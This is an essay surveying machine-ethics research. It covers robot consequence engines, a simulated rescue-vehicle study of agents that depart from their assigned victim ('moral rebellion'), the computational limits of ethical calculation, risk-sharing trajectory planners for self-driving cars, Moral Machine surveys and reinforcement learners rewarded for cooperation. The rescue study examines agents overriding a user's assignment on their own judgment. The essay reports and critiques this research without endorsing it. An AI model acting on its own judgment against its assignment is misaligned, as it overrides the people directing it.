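Later researchers applied the same basic idea with different tools and tasks. One group developed a language for specifying consequence engines, as a step towards making them easier to verify. In a separate experiment, a robot watched a person choose between response buttons. For each of five actions it could take, it predicted whether she or the robot would receive a reward. If she moved towards the wrong button, it waved its arms to stop her and pointed out the right one. A robot that can predict both rewards could also use its predictions to gain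 its own reward even if she lost hers, so whether it acts ethically depends on whose reward its designers program it to count.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts that had given real robots even limited moral principles, the Andersons' and their own. Other work was mostly theoretical or done in simulation.

### Five agents with an assigned victim

In *Moral Rebel Agents* (September 2026), Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo also worked in simulation, but on a harder problem. A user tells a rescue vehicle to save a particular victim, and the vehicle comes across others on the way. The researchers examine when an agent should depart from its assigned task for moral reasons, which they call moral rebellion.

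The vehicle moves on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims, a safe haven in one corner and five hazard zones, each four cells by four. It can carry two victims at a time. Every victim has a deadline of 45 time units, after which the vehicle can no longer save anyone still waiting. A rescue counts once the vehicle has delivered the victim to the safe haven. Five agents drove the vehicle, all with the same planning software:

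- The amoral agent goes for the assigned victim and ignores both hazards and other victims.
- The utilitarian agent also stops for other victims when a utility test favours it.
- The deontic agent goes only for the assigned victim but keeps out of hazard zones.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent stops for other victims and keeps out of hazard zones.
- The dutiful agent does the same, but it stops for someone else only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

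The utility test uses this formula:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carried − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

"Rescued" is the number of victims delivered to the haven, and "carried" is the number in the vehicle. When another victim is within five cells, the agent predicts the state that would result from driving there and picking that victim up. If that state has a higher U than the present one, the agent makes the detour.

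Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran each agent on the same 1,000 random scenarios with and without a hazard penalty. With the penalty, entering a hazard cell took six time units instead of the usual one. Entering a hazard cell counted as breaking a norm in both conditions. The table shows how often each agent completed the assigned rescue.

| Agent | With hazard penalty | Without hazard penalty |
|---|---|---|
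| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Low | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

Without the penalty, the amoral agent gets a perfect score because it drives straight to the assigned victim, and even the longest trip on the grid, from corner to corner, takes 38 moves, which is within the deadline. With the penalty, driving through hazard zones sometimes makes it miss the deadline, and it does worse than the deontic agent, which drives around the zones.

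The deontic agent's failures have a different cause. Removing the penalty made almost no difference to it, and it still lost about 19 in every 100 assigned victims. The five hazard zones cover up to 80 of the 400 cells, so if victims can start anywhere, a little under a fifth of them will start inside one. Most of the victims the agent lost were therefore probably in hazard zones it would not enter. Without the penalty, entering a zone causes no delay, and the simulation does not include damage to the vehicle or injury to anyone in it. A utilitarian would see no reason to leave those victims behind, but the study records the agent's behaviour as perfect compliance with the norm.

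### One detour

The utilitarian agent's poor completion rate comes from its utility test. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues illustrate their agents with an assigned victim, John, and two others, Sheila and Max. Suppose 24 time units have passed, 21 remain, and no route has hazards. John is 18 moves from the agent, and Max is 2 moves beyond him. Sheila is 4 moves from the agent in another direction and 20 moves from John. These distances are invented.

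Nobody is yet rescued, carried or dead, so U is now −24. If the vehicle drives to Sheila and picks her up, it will be carrying one victim at time 28, so U will be 50 − 28 = 22. The detour raises U by 46, so the agent takes it. It then has 17 time units left and John is 20 moves away, so he dies. Max, at least 18 moves away, dies too. Neither death affected the test, because both men were still alive in the state the agent predicted.

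| Plan | Delivered | Dead | U before subtracting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour to Sheila | Sheila | John and Max | 100 − 200 = −100 |
| Straight to John, then Max | John and Max | Sheila | 200 − 100 = 100 |

Under the agent's own formula, the detour that appeared to gain 46 points ends up scoring about 200 points lower than driving on. Differences in travel time are far too small to change this.

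Almost any detour would pass the test. On clear ground, a victim within five cells is at most ten moves away, so picking that victim up gains at least 40 points unless someone else dies during those moves. In effect, the agent picks up anyone nearby if there is room. The expected utility formula compares each option with the others, but the agent wrongly compares the result of a detour with the present moment, without calculating what it would achieve by carrying on to John.

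### Poor foresight or a poor aim

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that their results reveal the limits of purely utilitarian reasoning. Their evidence supports only their narrower claim that maximising *immediate* utility does not necessarily give the best overall performance.

The formula gives John no extra weight for being the assigned victim. If he and Sheila were the only victims and the vehicle could save only one of them, one person would die either way, and a utilitarian would be indifferent apart from the travel time. A low completion rate is therefore a failure by utilitarian standards only if fewer people survive as a result.

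The average number of rescues is more informative. Without the hazard penalty, the dutiful agent saved 1.540 victims per scenario and the utilitarian-deontic agent saved 1.361. Together with the completion rates, these averages show where the difference comes from.

| Rescued in 1,000 scenarios | Dutiful | Utilitarian-deontic |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned victims | 811 | 507 |
| Other victims | 729 | 854 |
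| Total | 1,540 | 1,361 |

The utilitarian-deontic agent saved 125 more of the other victims than the dutiful agent did, but 304 fewer of the assigned ones, so it saved 179 fewer people in total. Someone who cared only about the number of survivors would therefore install the dutiful agent. This counts against using the short-sighted test to maximise welfare, but not against the aim of maximising welfare.

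It is also unclear how much of the dutiful agent's advantage comes from keeping commitments. Before a detour, it checks whether it could still reach the assigned victim before the deadline. This check enforces a commitment, but it also involves predicting further ahead than the utility test does. Each agent in the study had both the commitment and the longer prediction, or neither. Separating their effects would take a sixth agent that predicts the final result of each plan and chooses the one with the highest U, with no special concern for the assigned victim. Building one looks feasible because the existing agents already replan the rest of the mission when they make a detour. They could do this before deciding and compare the new plan's result with the original's.

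A far-sighted utilitarian agent would refuse the detour to Sheila, as the dutiful agent does. But if the vehicle could save two other victims only by giving up on John, the utilitarian agent would abandon him, while the dutiful agent would still go to him. Readers can't tell from the study's averages how often such cases arise, and therefore whether a duty to the assigned victim would save fewer lives than good utilitarian planning.

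A utilitarian might still want the vehicle to give the assignment some weight. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues mention team coordination as one source of commitments, and in a real rescue other crews may have left John to this vehicle because they were told it was coming. If vehicles often abandoned their assignments, crews would have to double-check one another and would reach fewer people. A simulation with one vehicle leaves out these effects on welfare.

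### What the simulation leaves out

The written rules do not fully match the reported behaviour. The utilitarian agent is supposed to accept hazards when the benefits outweigh them, and it broke the hazard norm more often than any other agent. But its written rule excludes any victim in a hazard zone. The most likely explanation is that it drove through hazard zones to reach victims outside them, as it does in the paper's illustration.

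This explanation does not account for why the utilitarian-deontic agent never entered a hazard zone. Its written test also considers only where the victim is, not the route, so under the written rules both agents would accept the same detours. Some other part of the software must have kept the utilitarian-deontic agent on safe routes, and anyone trying to reproduce the study from the written rules would have to guess how.

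The dutiful agent is also allowed only one extra rescue per mission, a limit the utilitarian-deontic agent doesn't have. This often makes no difference because the vehicle has room for two, but it is another reason not to attribute the whole gap between the agents to commitment.

The scenarios are simple in ways that matter to a utilitarian. All the victims have the same deadline, and every move has the effect the agent expects, so the agents never have to weigh a probable rescue against an unlikely one. The study also uses a single set of values, in which a carried victim is worth half as much as a delivered one, although a victim already in the vehicle is fairly sure to reach the haven. Lowering the 50 to 5 would make the agent refuse the more distant detours, but it would still decide for the wrong reason, because its calculation would still omit John's death.

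### The cost of looking further ahead

An agent can foresee such deaths if it predicts further ahead, but that takes more computation. Every half second, Robot A could simulate about 300 seconds of events, which it used to follow 30 possible moves for 10 seconds each. With the same amount of computation, it could have followed 10 moves for 30 seconds each, or 300 moves for one second each.

Planning several moves in a row takes much more computing time. If A can choose any of 30 moves and then any of 30 again, there are 900 possible sequences, each lasting 20 seconds. Simulating them all separately would take 18,000 simulated seconds, or 30 seconds of real time. Sequences of three moves would take more than 22 minutes, and H would have reached the hole long before then.

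The rescue vehicle did not face this difficulty. If it knew where all five victims were, it could fetch one of them in 5 ways or two of them in 20 ways, counting the order, so it had only 25 plans to compare for a trip. Finding the quickest route between two cells is also easy for a computer. The agent's short horizon was therefore a design choice, not a result of limited computing power.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, studies how quickly the required computation grows in general. The paper uses the standard test from computer science. A problem of size n is tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n or n², and intractable if the number grows faster than any such power, as 2ⁿ does.

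He begins with the easiest case for the consequentialist. An "oracle" instantly gives the value of the outcome of any act or plan, so the agent doesn't have to predict anything and only has to find the best one. Choosing a single act from n acts takes n questions to the oracle. But acts can have different effects in combination, so the agent has to ask about each combination separately. If order matters too, it has to ask about each order.

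| Possible acts | Single acts | Combinations | Combinations in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

With n available acts, there are at most n² plans of no more than two acts, which is why the rescue vehicle had only 25 to consider. If plans can be any length, their number grows as 2ⁿ when the order of acts doesn't matter and as n! when it does. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 210 years to check the number of plans in the last entry of the table. Even this model understates the difficulty, because it excludes plans that repeat an act and assumes that nothing changes while the agent calculates.

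Real agents have to predict the outcomes of their actions from what they know. A common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which facts affect the probabilities of which others. Stenseke's example is a trolley problem with eight yes-or-no facts, including whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining, whether the train operators are stressed and whether someone pulls the lever. Eight such facts can combine in 256 ways, but 50 can combine in about 10¹⁵.

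Often the structure of the network makes most of these combinations unnecessary. If each fact depends only on the one before it, the work grows only in proportion to the number of facts. But when the network can have any structure, calculating an exact probability is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

The problem becomes harder still when the world keeps changing and the agent sees only part of it. Finding the best policy for a limited period is then intractable, and with no time limit it is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. This is awkward for utilitarians, who normally count all of an act's consequences, however late they come. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) lists the period over which outcomes matter, whether minutes or years, among the things a builder has to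 decide before implementing a theory in a machine.

One of his examples resembles robot A's dilemma. A kindergarten has more children than babysitters, and an unwatched child may get into mischief. The manager must keep deciding whom to watch while the other children keep moving. Computer scientists call this the restless bandit problem, and finding the best policy is intractable even when every change is predictable.

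### How much the results prove

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and he is open about the assumptions behind this conclusion. The NP-hardness results imply intractability only if P ≠ NP, a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists accept but nobody has proved. The conjecture is, roughly, that some problems whose answers are quick to check have no quick method of solution. The results also concern exact solutions and describe how the work grows in the worst case, so we can infer little from them about typical or small cases. For example, an agent with four possible acts can easily check all its plans, since there are at most 64.

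"Perfect" is also a very high standard. No human finds the best plan every time either. A utilitarian who treats the theory as a criterion of rightness, not a decision procedure, can accept that no agent always meets that criterion. Stenseke anticipates this reply and asks what the point of moral theory is if it can't inform decisions in practice. He proposes that a theory meant to guide action should only require agents to solve problems that are tractable for them.

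Utilitarianism can inform decisions without requiring anyone to solve an intractable problem. The comparison between 1,540 and 1,361 rescues required running two procedures that need little computation on the same scenarios and counting the survivors, without searching through all possible plans. The result gives a designer a good utilitarian reason to choose the procedure that rescued more people. There may be a much better procedure that nobody has tried, but that is true of most practical decisions.

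The natural response to the complexity results is to approximate. An approximation algorithm in the strict sense comes with a guarantee, for example that its plan will always achieve at least half the value of the best one. Many problems that are intractable to solve exactly have fast approximations of this kind. Stenseke mainly questions how to justify the shortfall. If the best plan has a moral value of 100 and the approximation achieves 50, someone has to explain why 50 is acceptable, and the explanation will differ from case to case.

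This doubt is less serious for a utilitarian than it looks, because calculating takes time and time affects welfare. Suppose a quick method finds a plan that saves three of five trapped people. An exact method would find a plan to save all five, but it needs 20 minutes, and by then only two can still be saved. The quick method is better by the utilitarian's own standard, without a separate threshold of acceptability. The agent must still estimate how long a calculation will take and how much it is likely to improve the plan, and these estimates will sometimes be wrong.

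Some problems are hard even to approximate, which is a stronger objection. Approximating the probabilities in a Bayesian network of arbitrary structure is NP-hard. In the restless bandit problem, even determining whether the best policy earns any reward is intractable, so no fast method can guarantee how close it comes to the best policy. The vehicle's rule of picking up whoever is nearby has no such guarantee, and neither do many rules of thumb that people use. These methods may work well in familiar conditions, but only testing can show whether they do.

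Restricting the problem can make approximation feasible again. One fast method for Bayesian networks works if no conditional probability is extreme, and in particular if none is close to zero. That assumption may be reasonable for traffic on a pavement, but it fits a chemical plant poorly, because the designers there worry most about a chain of very unlikely failures. A machine that left those out would miss much of the expected harm.

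Following rules instead of calculating outcomes also saves less computation than it seems to. Stenseke cites an earlier analysis in which checking a plan against simple deontological rules took time proportional to the plan's length, while checking whether it was permissible on utilitarian grounds was intractable. However, he rejects the general claim that deontology is computationally simpler. A rule is quick to follow only because someone has already worked out which rule to use and when it applies. A rule that worked well in the past may also keep an agent from discovering something better.

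The dutiful agent's rule takes very little computing. Before each detour, the agent makes one extra calculation, the time it would need to reach its assigned victim afterwards. But the rule works well partly because every victim in the simulation has the same deadline and no victim is worse off than another. If John could safely wait two hours and Sheila had ten minutes to live, the designers would have to decide again what the vehicle should check.

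## Self-driving cars that share out the risk of harm

Unlike the simulated rescue vehicle, which had exact information about the result of each move, a self-driving car on a public road has to work with probabilities. It also affects people's safety long before any crash. When it overtakes a cyclist, leaving more space makes the cyclist safer but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Each possible path gives everyone nearby some probability of a collision and some likely severity of injury, so the car's choice of path divides the risk among them.

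Public discussion has mostly been about a much rarer situation, in which a car cannot stop and must kill one group of people or another. This is a version of the trolley problem, but Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) point out a difference. A trolley stays on its track unless somebody diverts it, whereas a car's software computes every path it considers and has no default path, so it has no obvious way of "doing nothing".

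### How the planner chooses a path

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe open-source software that distributes risk deliberately. The planner, which appeared in a journal in 2023, repeats four steps throughout a drive:

1. It generates many possible paths, each with its own speeds, and estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user.
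2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a set maximum risk drops to a lower level.
3. It calculates a cost for every path in the highest level that contains any.
4. It selects the path with the lowest cost, and the car follows it until the next time step.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm, R = p × H. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the planner calculates p from that prediction. H runs from 0 for a harmless collision to 1 for the greatest possible harm. It comes from a statistical model of American crash records and depends on the change in speed that the collision would cause:

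Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. The square root gives the speed at which A and B meet, and the fraction gives A's share of the change in velocity. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with her bicycle, she takes about 94 per cent of the change and the car takes 6 per cent.

Geisslinger and colleagues left out property damage, age and gender. They also declined to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong injury, and they calibrated H to the probability of an injury rated serious or worse. As a result, a crash that would probably kill someone can get the same score as one that would probably cause a serious injury that heals, although a utilitarian would want to score them differently.

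The cost of a valid path covers risk, comfort and travel time. If no valid path exists, only risk counts. The risk part is a weighted sum:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk across all the road users the car has detected. This is the utilitarian term, since the number of people is the same on every path.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it penalises inequality.
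- J_M is the greatest harm that any road user would suffer in a collision, however improbable, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It represents priority for the worst-off, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls.
- J_R is a deduction for responsibility. It reduces the weight given to the risks of people who create danger themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules.

### Passing a cyclist

Suppose an empty self-driving taxi is behind a cyclist on a narrow road while another car approaches. The taxi can swing wide and pass quickly, or stay in its lane and pass slowly with little room.

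| Path | Person | Probability of collision | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide and fast | Cyclist | 0.5% | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| Wide and fast | Oncoming driver | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Close and slow | Cyclist | 2% | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| Close and slow | Oncoming driver | 0 | None | 0 |

Leaving responsibility aside, the planner's terms come out as follows.

| Term | Wide and fast | Close and slow |
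|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Difference in risk | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Greatest harm, with γ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The average favours the wide path, which would cause about 400 serious injuries over 100,000 such passes, compared with about 600 for the close path. The worst-off term favours the close path because it depends only on how bad a collision would be.

With equal weights, the wide path scores 0.604 and the close path 0.309. The taxi takes the path with the lower score, so it passes close to the cyclist. The worst-off term dominates because it doesn't multiply the harm by its small probability. Geisslinger and colleagues included γ to shrink this term, but the result then depends on the size of γ. The taxi still passes close if γ is 10 but swings wide if γ is 11.

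The close pass is also a strange way to protect the worst-off, because the cyclist faces the greatest harm on either path and passing close doubles her chance of a serious injury. A term that used the greatest *risk* would favour the wide path, as the average does. The best defence of using harm is that H doesn't distinguish deaths from other serious injuries, and faster collisions are more likely to kill. But putting deaths on the harm scale would be simpler.

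Even with a better harm scale, minimising total risk can conflict with protecting the worst-off person. Suppose one path gives the cyclist a risk of 0.005 and the driver none, while another gives each of them 0.003. A car that minimises total risk would take the first path, because 0.005 is less than 0.006, and so put all the risk on the cyclist. Many people would think that unfair, and a utilitarian has to say that the lower total justifies it.

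The equality term has a different problem, which philosophers call levelling down: it can lead the planner to endanger one person without helping anyone else. Suppose the taxi on the wide path could drift towards the oncoming car, raising the driver's risk from 0.001 to 0.002 without making the cyclist any safer. The average risk would rise by 0.0005, but the difference between the two risks would fall by 0.001, so with equal weights the cost function would favour drifting. Giving equality less than half the weight of the average prevents this, however many people are on the road.

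The responsibility term has a possible utilitarian justification. If pedestrians learn that self-driving cars always stop, some may step out in front of them, and giving less weight to the risk these pedestrians face might discourage this. But the car would also give less weight to the risk faced by someone running from an attacker, as Geisslinger and colleagues recognise.

They keep the discount below 100 per cent so that nobody's safety is ignored entirely. But the printed formula divides each person's risk by the number of road users without dividing the deduction. With ten people on the road and a 40 per cent discount, it would add a tenth of a speeding driver's risk to the cost function and subtract four tenths, so the planner would count danger to her as a benefit. This is probably a mistake, because the paper says the planner should never try to increase such a person's risk without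 any benefit.

The car applies the limit on acceptable risk before it compares any of these costs. A limit of 0.005 per person would rule out the close pass, so the taxi would have to swing wide or wait behind the cyclist. A limit of 0.002 would rule out both passes. A limit of zero would keep the car from moving, so a society that wants cars has to accept some risk.

### What the simulations found

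Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights on 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they examined the 100 highest for each group. Pedestrians and cyclists faced significantly lower risks under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar. The harm in simulated crashes mostly followed this pattern, but for other road users as a whole it was about the same under both planners. There were too few crashes to draw firm conclusions about harm.

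The team left out the responsibility term because the other road users in the simulation did not react to the car. The comparison also did not include a planner that minimised only average risk. Such a planner would already give cyclists more room, because they suffer more harm in a collision. The results are therefore good evidence for counting other people's risks, but they don't show that the equality and worst-off terms improve on the utilitarian one. In 2023 the software had run only in simulation, and the Technical University of Munich, where the team worked, planned road tests with a research vehicle (TUM, 2023).

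Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the planner estimates risk only from the car's perspective. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may be able to detect that the manoeuvre is safe when the other driver cannot. They simulated 683 scenarios in which the car minimised its own risk, the risk from other road users' perspectives, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, using the average cut the risk per other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the car's by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. Minimising only the others' risk gave the worst overall result, because the car took on so much risk. This result fits impartial beneficence, which gives the people in the car the same weight as everyone else.

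Some of the reported percentage reduction may be in how dangerous the car seems rather than how dangerous it is. A collision involves both vehicles or neither, so the car should predict injuries using the better-informed estimate of the collision's probability. The other driver's uncertainty still matters to a utilitarian because it may frighten her or make her swerve, but the other vehicles in these simulations never reacted, and Tolksdorf and colleagues set those vehicles' uncertainty by hand. Tolksdorf and colleagues are also wrong to claim that the earlier planner ignored differences in severity, since its harm formula gives the cyclist and the car different values.

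### Cars that people want others to buy

Earlier research concentrated on fatal dilemmas. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of 182 to 451 American participants each. In one survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

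Participants were reluctant to buy such a car, however. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised deaths was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. When the researchers asked about government regulation that would minimise deaths, the median likelihood of buying a regulated car was 21, compared with 59 for an unregulated one.

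Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that requiring self-driving cars to be utilitarian could increase deaths by delaying the switch from human drivers. As an invented example, suppose that for every million cars, human drivers cause 100 deaths a year, passenger-protecting cars 12 and utilitarian cars 10. If 60 per cent of people would buy the protective car but only 20 per cent the utilitarian one, and everyone else kept driving themselves, there would be about 47 deaths with the protective car on sale and 82 with only the utilitarian one. A utilitarian regulator should then allow the protective car. Bonnefon and colleagues warn, however, that attitudes may change as the technology becomes familiar.

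### Forty million decisions

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used an online game to collect 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a car was about to crash and the player chose who would die. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and whether they were crossing legally. Researchers have since given similar dilemmas to language models.

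*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) reports the size of each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For example, the figure of 0.51 for numbers means that the probability of sparing the larger group was 51 percentage points higher than that of sparing the smaller.

| Preference for sparing | Difference |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
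| Young over old | 0.49 |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit people | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Whoever lives if the car stays on course | 0.06 |

Players agreed with utilitarians that it is better to save more people, and a utilitarian who counts years of life can also explain some preference for saving the young. Players' preference for saving people of high status is hard to defend on any theory that counts people's welfare equally. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and strongest in a group of mostly Latin American ones.

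### What the dilemmas can tell us

Critics object that real drivers rarely face such choices and never know the outcomes for certain. Awad and colleagues reply that we need to agree on a policy however rare the cases are. Paulo and colleagues add that philosophers learn more from comparing answers to two cases that differ in one respect than from the answer to one strange case. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but a manufacturer also needs to know how to weigh a 2 per cent chance of one injury against a 0.5 per cent chance of a worse one, which these scenarios do not cover.

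Forcing people to choose was a more serious flaw. Bigman and Gray (2020) found in *Life and death decisions* that 87.7 per cent of people saved women when they had to choose between women and men, but 97.9 per cent asked for equal treatment when they had that option. Awad and colleagues responded with data from 585,531 players who could adjust their results with sliders, and the strongest preferences remained. But these players had just made 13 choices, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that many wanted to stay consistent with those choices.

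Researchers still disagree about whether most participants in Bigman and Gray's second study preferred to save more lives. According to Paulo and colleagues, 81.6 per cent did and 17.9 per cent chose equality. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that these figures are the wrong way round. Paulo and colleagues' reading seems more likely, because Hölzer's would mean that support for equality on this question rose from 39.7 per cent in the first study to 81.6 per cent in the second. That would be surprising, since the second study's new wording reduced support for equality on the question about age from 77.3 to 61.1 per cent.

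It is also unclear what people meant by equality. They may have wanted the car to ignore personal characteristics, or to choose at random.

The philosopher John Harris rejects the whole project, arguing that majorities can be wrong and that quick answers in a game are not public morality. Paulo and colleagues agree that a poll cannot settle an ethical question, but think it can still inform a democratic decision. Their view seems right, especially for the planner's weights, since somebody has to choose them.

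Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, adds a technical objection. Current cars can't reliably detect people's age, gender or social status, and they can't always count the people in front of them. He argues that cars should brake by default in an emergency, because swerving introduces risks that they can't predict or control.

Existing rules point in that direction. Hölzer cites United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, which allows a car to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and other road users, causes no collision with anyone in the car's new path, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably. A car that follows this rule may not swerve into one person to save five. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires cars to reduce harm and give human life priority, and forbids weighing lives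 by personal characteristics.

A utilitarian can accept the ban on hitting one person to save five as a decision procedure if cars that attempt such calculations would often get them wrong. Hölzer gives no crash figures to show that braking works better, so the case for braking depends on how unreliable the car's predictions are, and better sensors would weaken it. Braking by default also doesn't settle how much room the taxi should give the cyclist before an emergency arises.

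### One theory or several

The planner's weights can represent how much total harm, equality and priority for the worst-off each matter, if its designers believe that all three do. But the designers may instead suspect that only one of these principles is correct, without knowing which. Under this moral uncertainty, the weights could represent how confident the designers are in each principle.

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, give a reason not to commit to a single moral theory: philosophers have not agreed on one, and engineers are in no better position to choose. Committing to one does have advantages. If the planner used only the average risk, each risk score would correspond to an expected number of serious injuries, which engineers could check against crash records. But if the theory is wrong, every car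 in the fleet will repeat the mistake.

Weighing several theories requires a common scale. Suppose the taxi's designer is 90 per cent confident that only average risk matters and 10 per cent confident that only the greatest harm does. With γ at 1, the wide path scores 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.0618 and the close path scores 0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0327. The taxi takes the path with the lower score, so it passes close, although its designer is 90 per cent confident that it shouldn't. The worst-off principle determines the choice because its numbers happen to be larger, and the taxi would take the wide path only if her confidence in that principle fell below about a third of one per cent.

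She could rescale the scores so that the gap between the best and worst path is 1 under each principle. The wide path then wins by 0.9 to 0.1. But rescaling removes information about how much is at stake, so a principle under which two paths barely differ gets as much influence as one under which they differ hugely. Kolker and colleagues describe a related difficulty for systems in which theories vote, since a utilitarian theory gives each act a score while a deontological one usually just permits or forbids it.

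Their own program uses a method from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which checks whether a decision would still be defensible after each possible outcome. If the taxi took the wide path and hit the cyclist, its operator could explain that passing close would have doubled her chance of serious injury. If it took the close path and hit her, the operator could say only that the taxi had been going slowly. This comparison favours the wide path without putting the principles on one scale, but somebody still has to judge which explanation is good enough.

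In a 2025 book reviewed by Hölzer, Paulo and Kirchmair propose preferring policies that fit both established moral theories and public preferences, with human rights as a tie-breaker. On age, for instance, the theories disagree and the surveys conflict, so the tie-breaker is the right to equal treatment. It would be harder to get a value for γ this way.

Geisslinger and colleagues want the weights to come from a social consensus among all road users, but they also consider letting individual users choose. These policies are very different because, judging by the 2015 surveys, many buyers would choose settings that protect themselves, and the cyclist has no say in what the owner of the car behind her chooses.

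## Learning agents rewarded for the common good

The taxi's planner compares paths using a formula its designers wrote in advance. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. Over many attempts, it learns to favour the actions that have led to the most reward, including reward that arrives later.

Designers can turn a moral theory into a reward by using it to decide what earns an agent points. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) did this for utilitarianism and several other theories, then had the learning agents play repeated games against each other.

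### Cooperating with a defector

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The 2023 study used these payoffs:

| Moves | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 6 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 1 for the cooperator, 4 for the defector | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 each | 4 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting instead of cooperating raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. A selfish learner therefore gains by defecting. A learner rewarded for the total payoff loses 1 by defecting, so it should cooperate even with someone who always defects, since the total is then 5 instead of 4.

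Tennant and colleagues compared six learners:

| Learner | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff |
| Utilitarian | Both players' payoffs added together |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 if the payoffs are equal, less if they differ |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Mixed | Half equality and half kindness, on the same scale |

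The equality reward is 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the two payoffs. It is 1 whether both players cooperate or both defect, and 0.4 when one gets 4 and the other gets 1.

Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated every pairing 100 times. The learners could see only the previous round's moves. They began by choosing at random and did so less and less often. By the end, they played the prisoner's dilemma like this:

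| Pairing | Result |
|---|---|
| Selfish with selfish or equality | Both defected in every run |
| Selfish with any of the other four | The selfish learner defected and the other cooperated in every run |
| Any two of utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed | Both cooperated in every run |
| Equality with equality | Both defected in half the runs |
| Equality with utilitarian, deontological, kindness or mixed | The equality learner exploited the other in 15 to 20 per cent of runs |

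The equality learner had not finished learning after 10,000 rounds. In longer runs it slowly came to cooperate fully.

Tennant and colleagues also tested two games in which defecting is less tempting. In the volunteer's dilemma, both players do worst if both defect, and in the stag hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too. Even the selfish learner sometimes cooperated. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed learners never exploited anyone in any of the three games, and their totals were equally high.

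The equal totals are unsurprising, because in all three games cooperating raises the total whatever the other player does. A learner that simply cooperates gets the best utilitarian result without calculating the total. The experiments show that rewarding the total can produce cooperation, but they can't distinguish a utilitarian learner from one that is merely kind.

Because the game is repeated, a cleverer utilitarian might not always cooperate. Defecting against a defector lowers the total from 5 to 4 for a round, but if it persuaded the other player to cooperate from then on, the total would rise to 6. These learners discounted rewards by 10 per cent per round, so up to six rounds of punishment would be worthwhile if they reliably led to lasting cooperation. The utilitarian learner did not adopt this strategy, and it might not have worked, because the selfish learner kept defecting against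 the equality learner even though that learner defected in return.

Selfish learners sometimes learn to cooperate, however. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), a population of self-interested learners converged on defection when they all adjusted their strategies at the same rate. When their learning rates varied, they converged on generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. Their payoffs were close to the best possible for the group, although none of them had a moral reward.

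### Mixed populations

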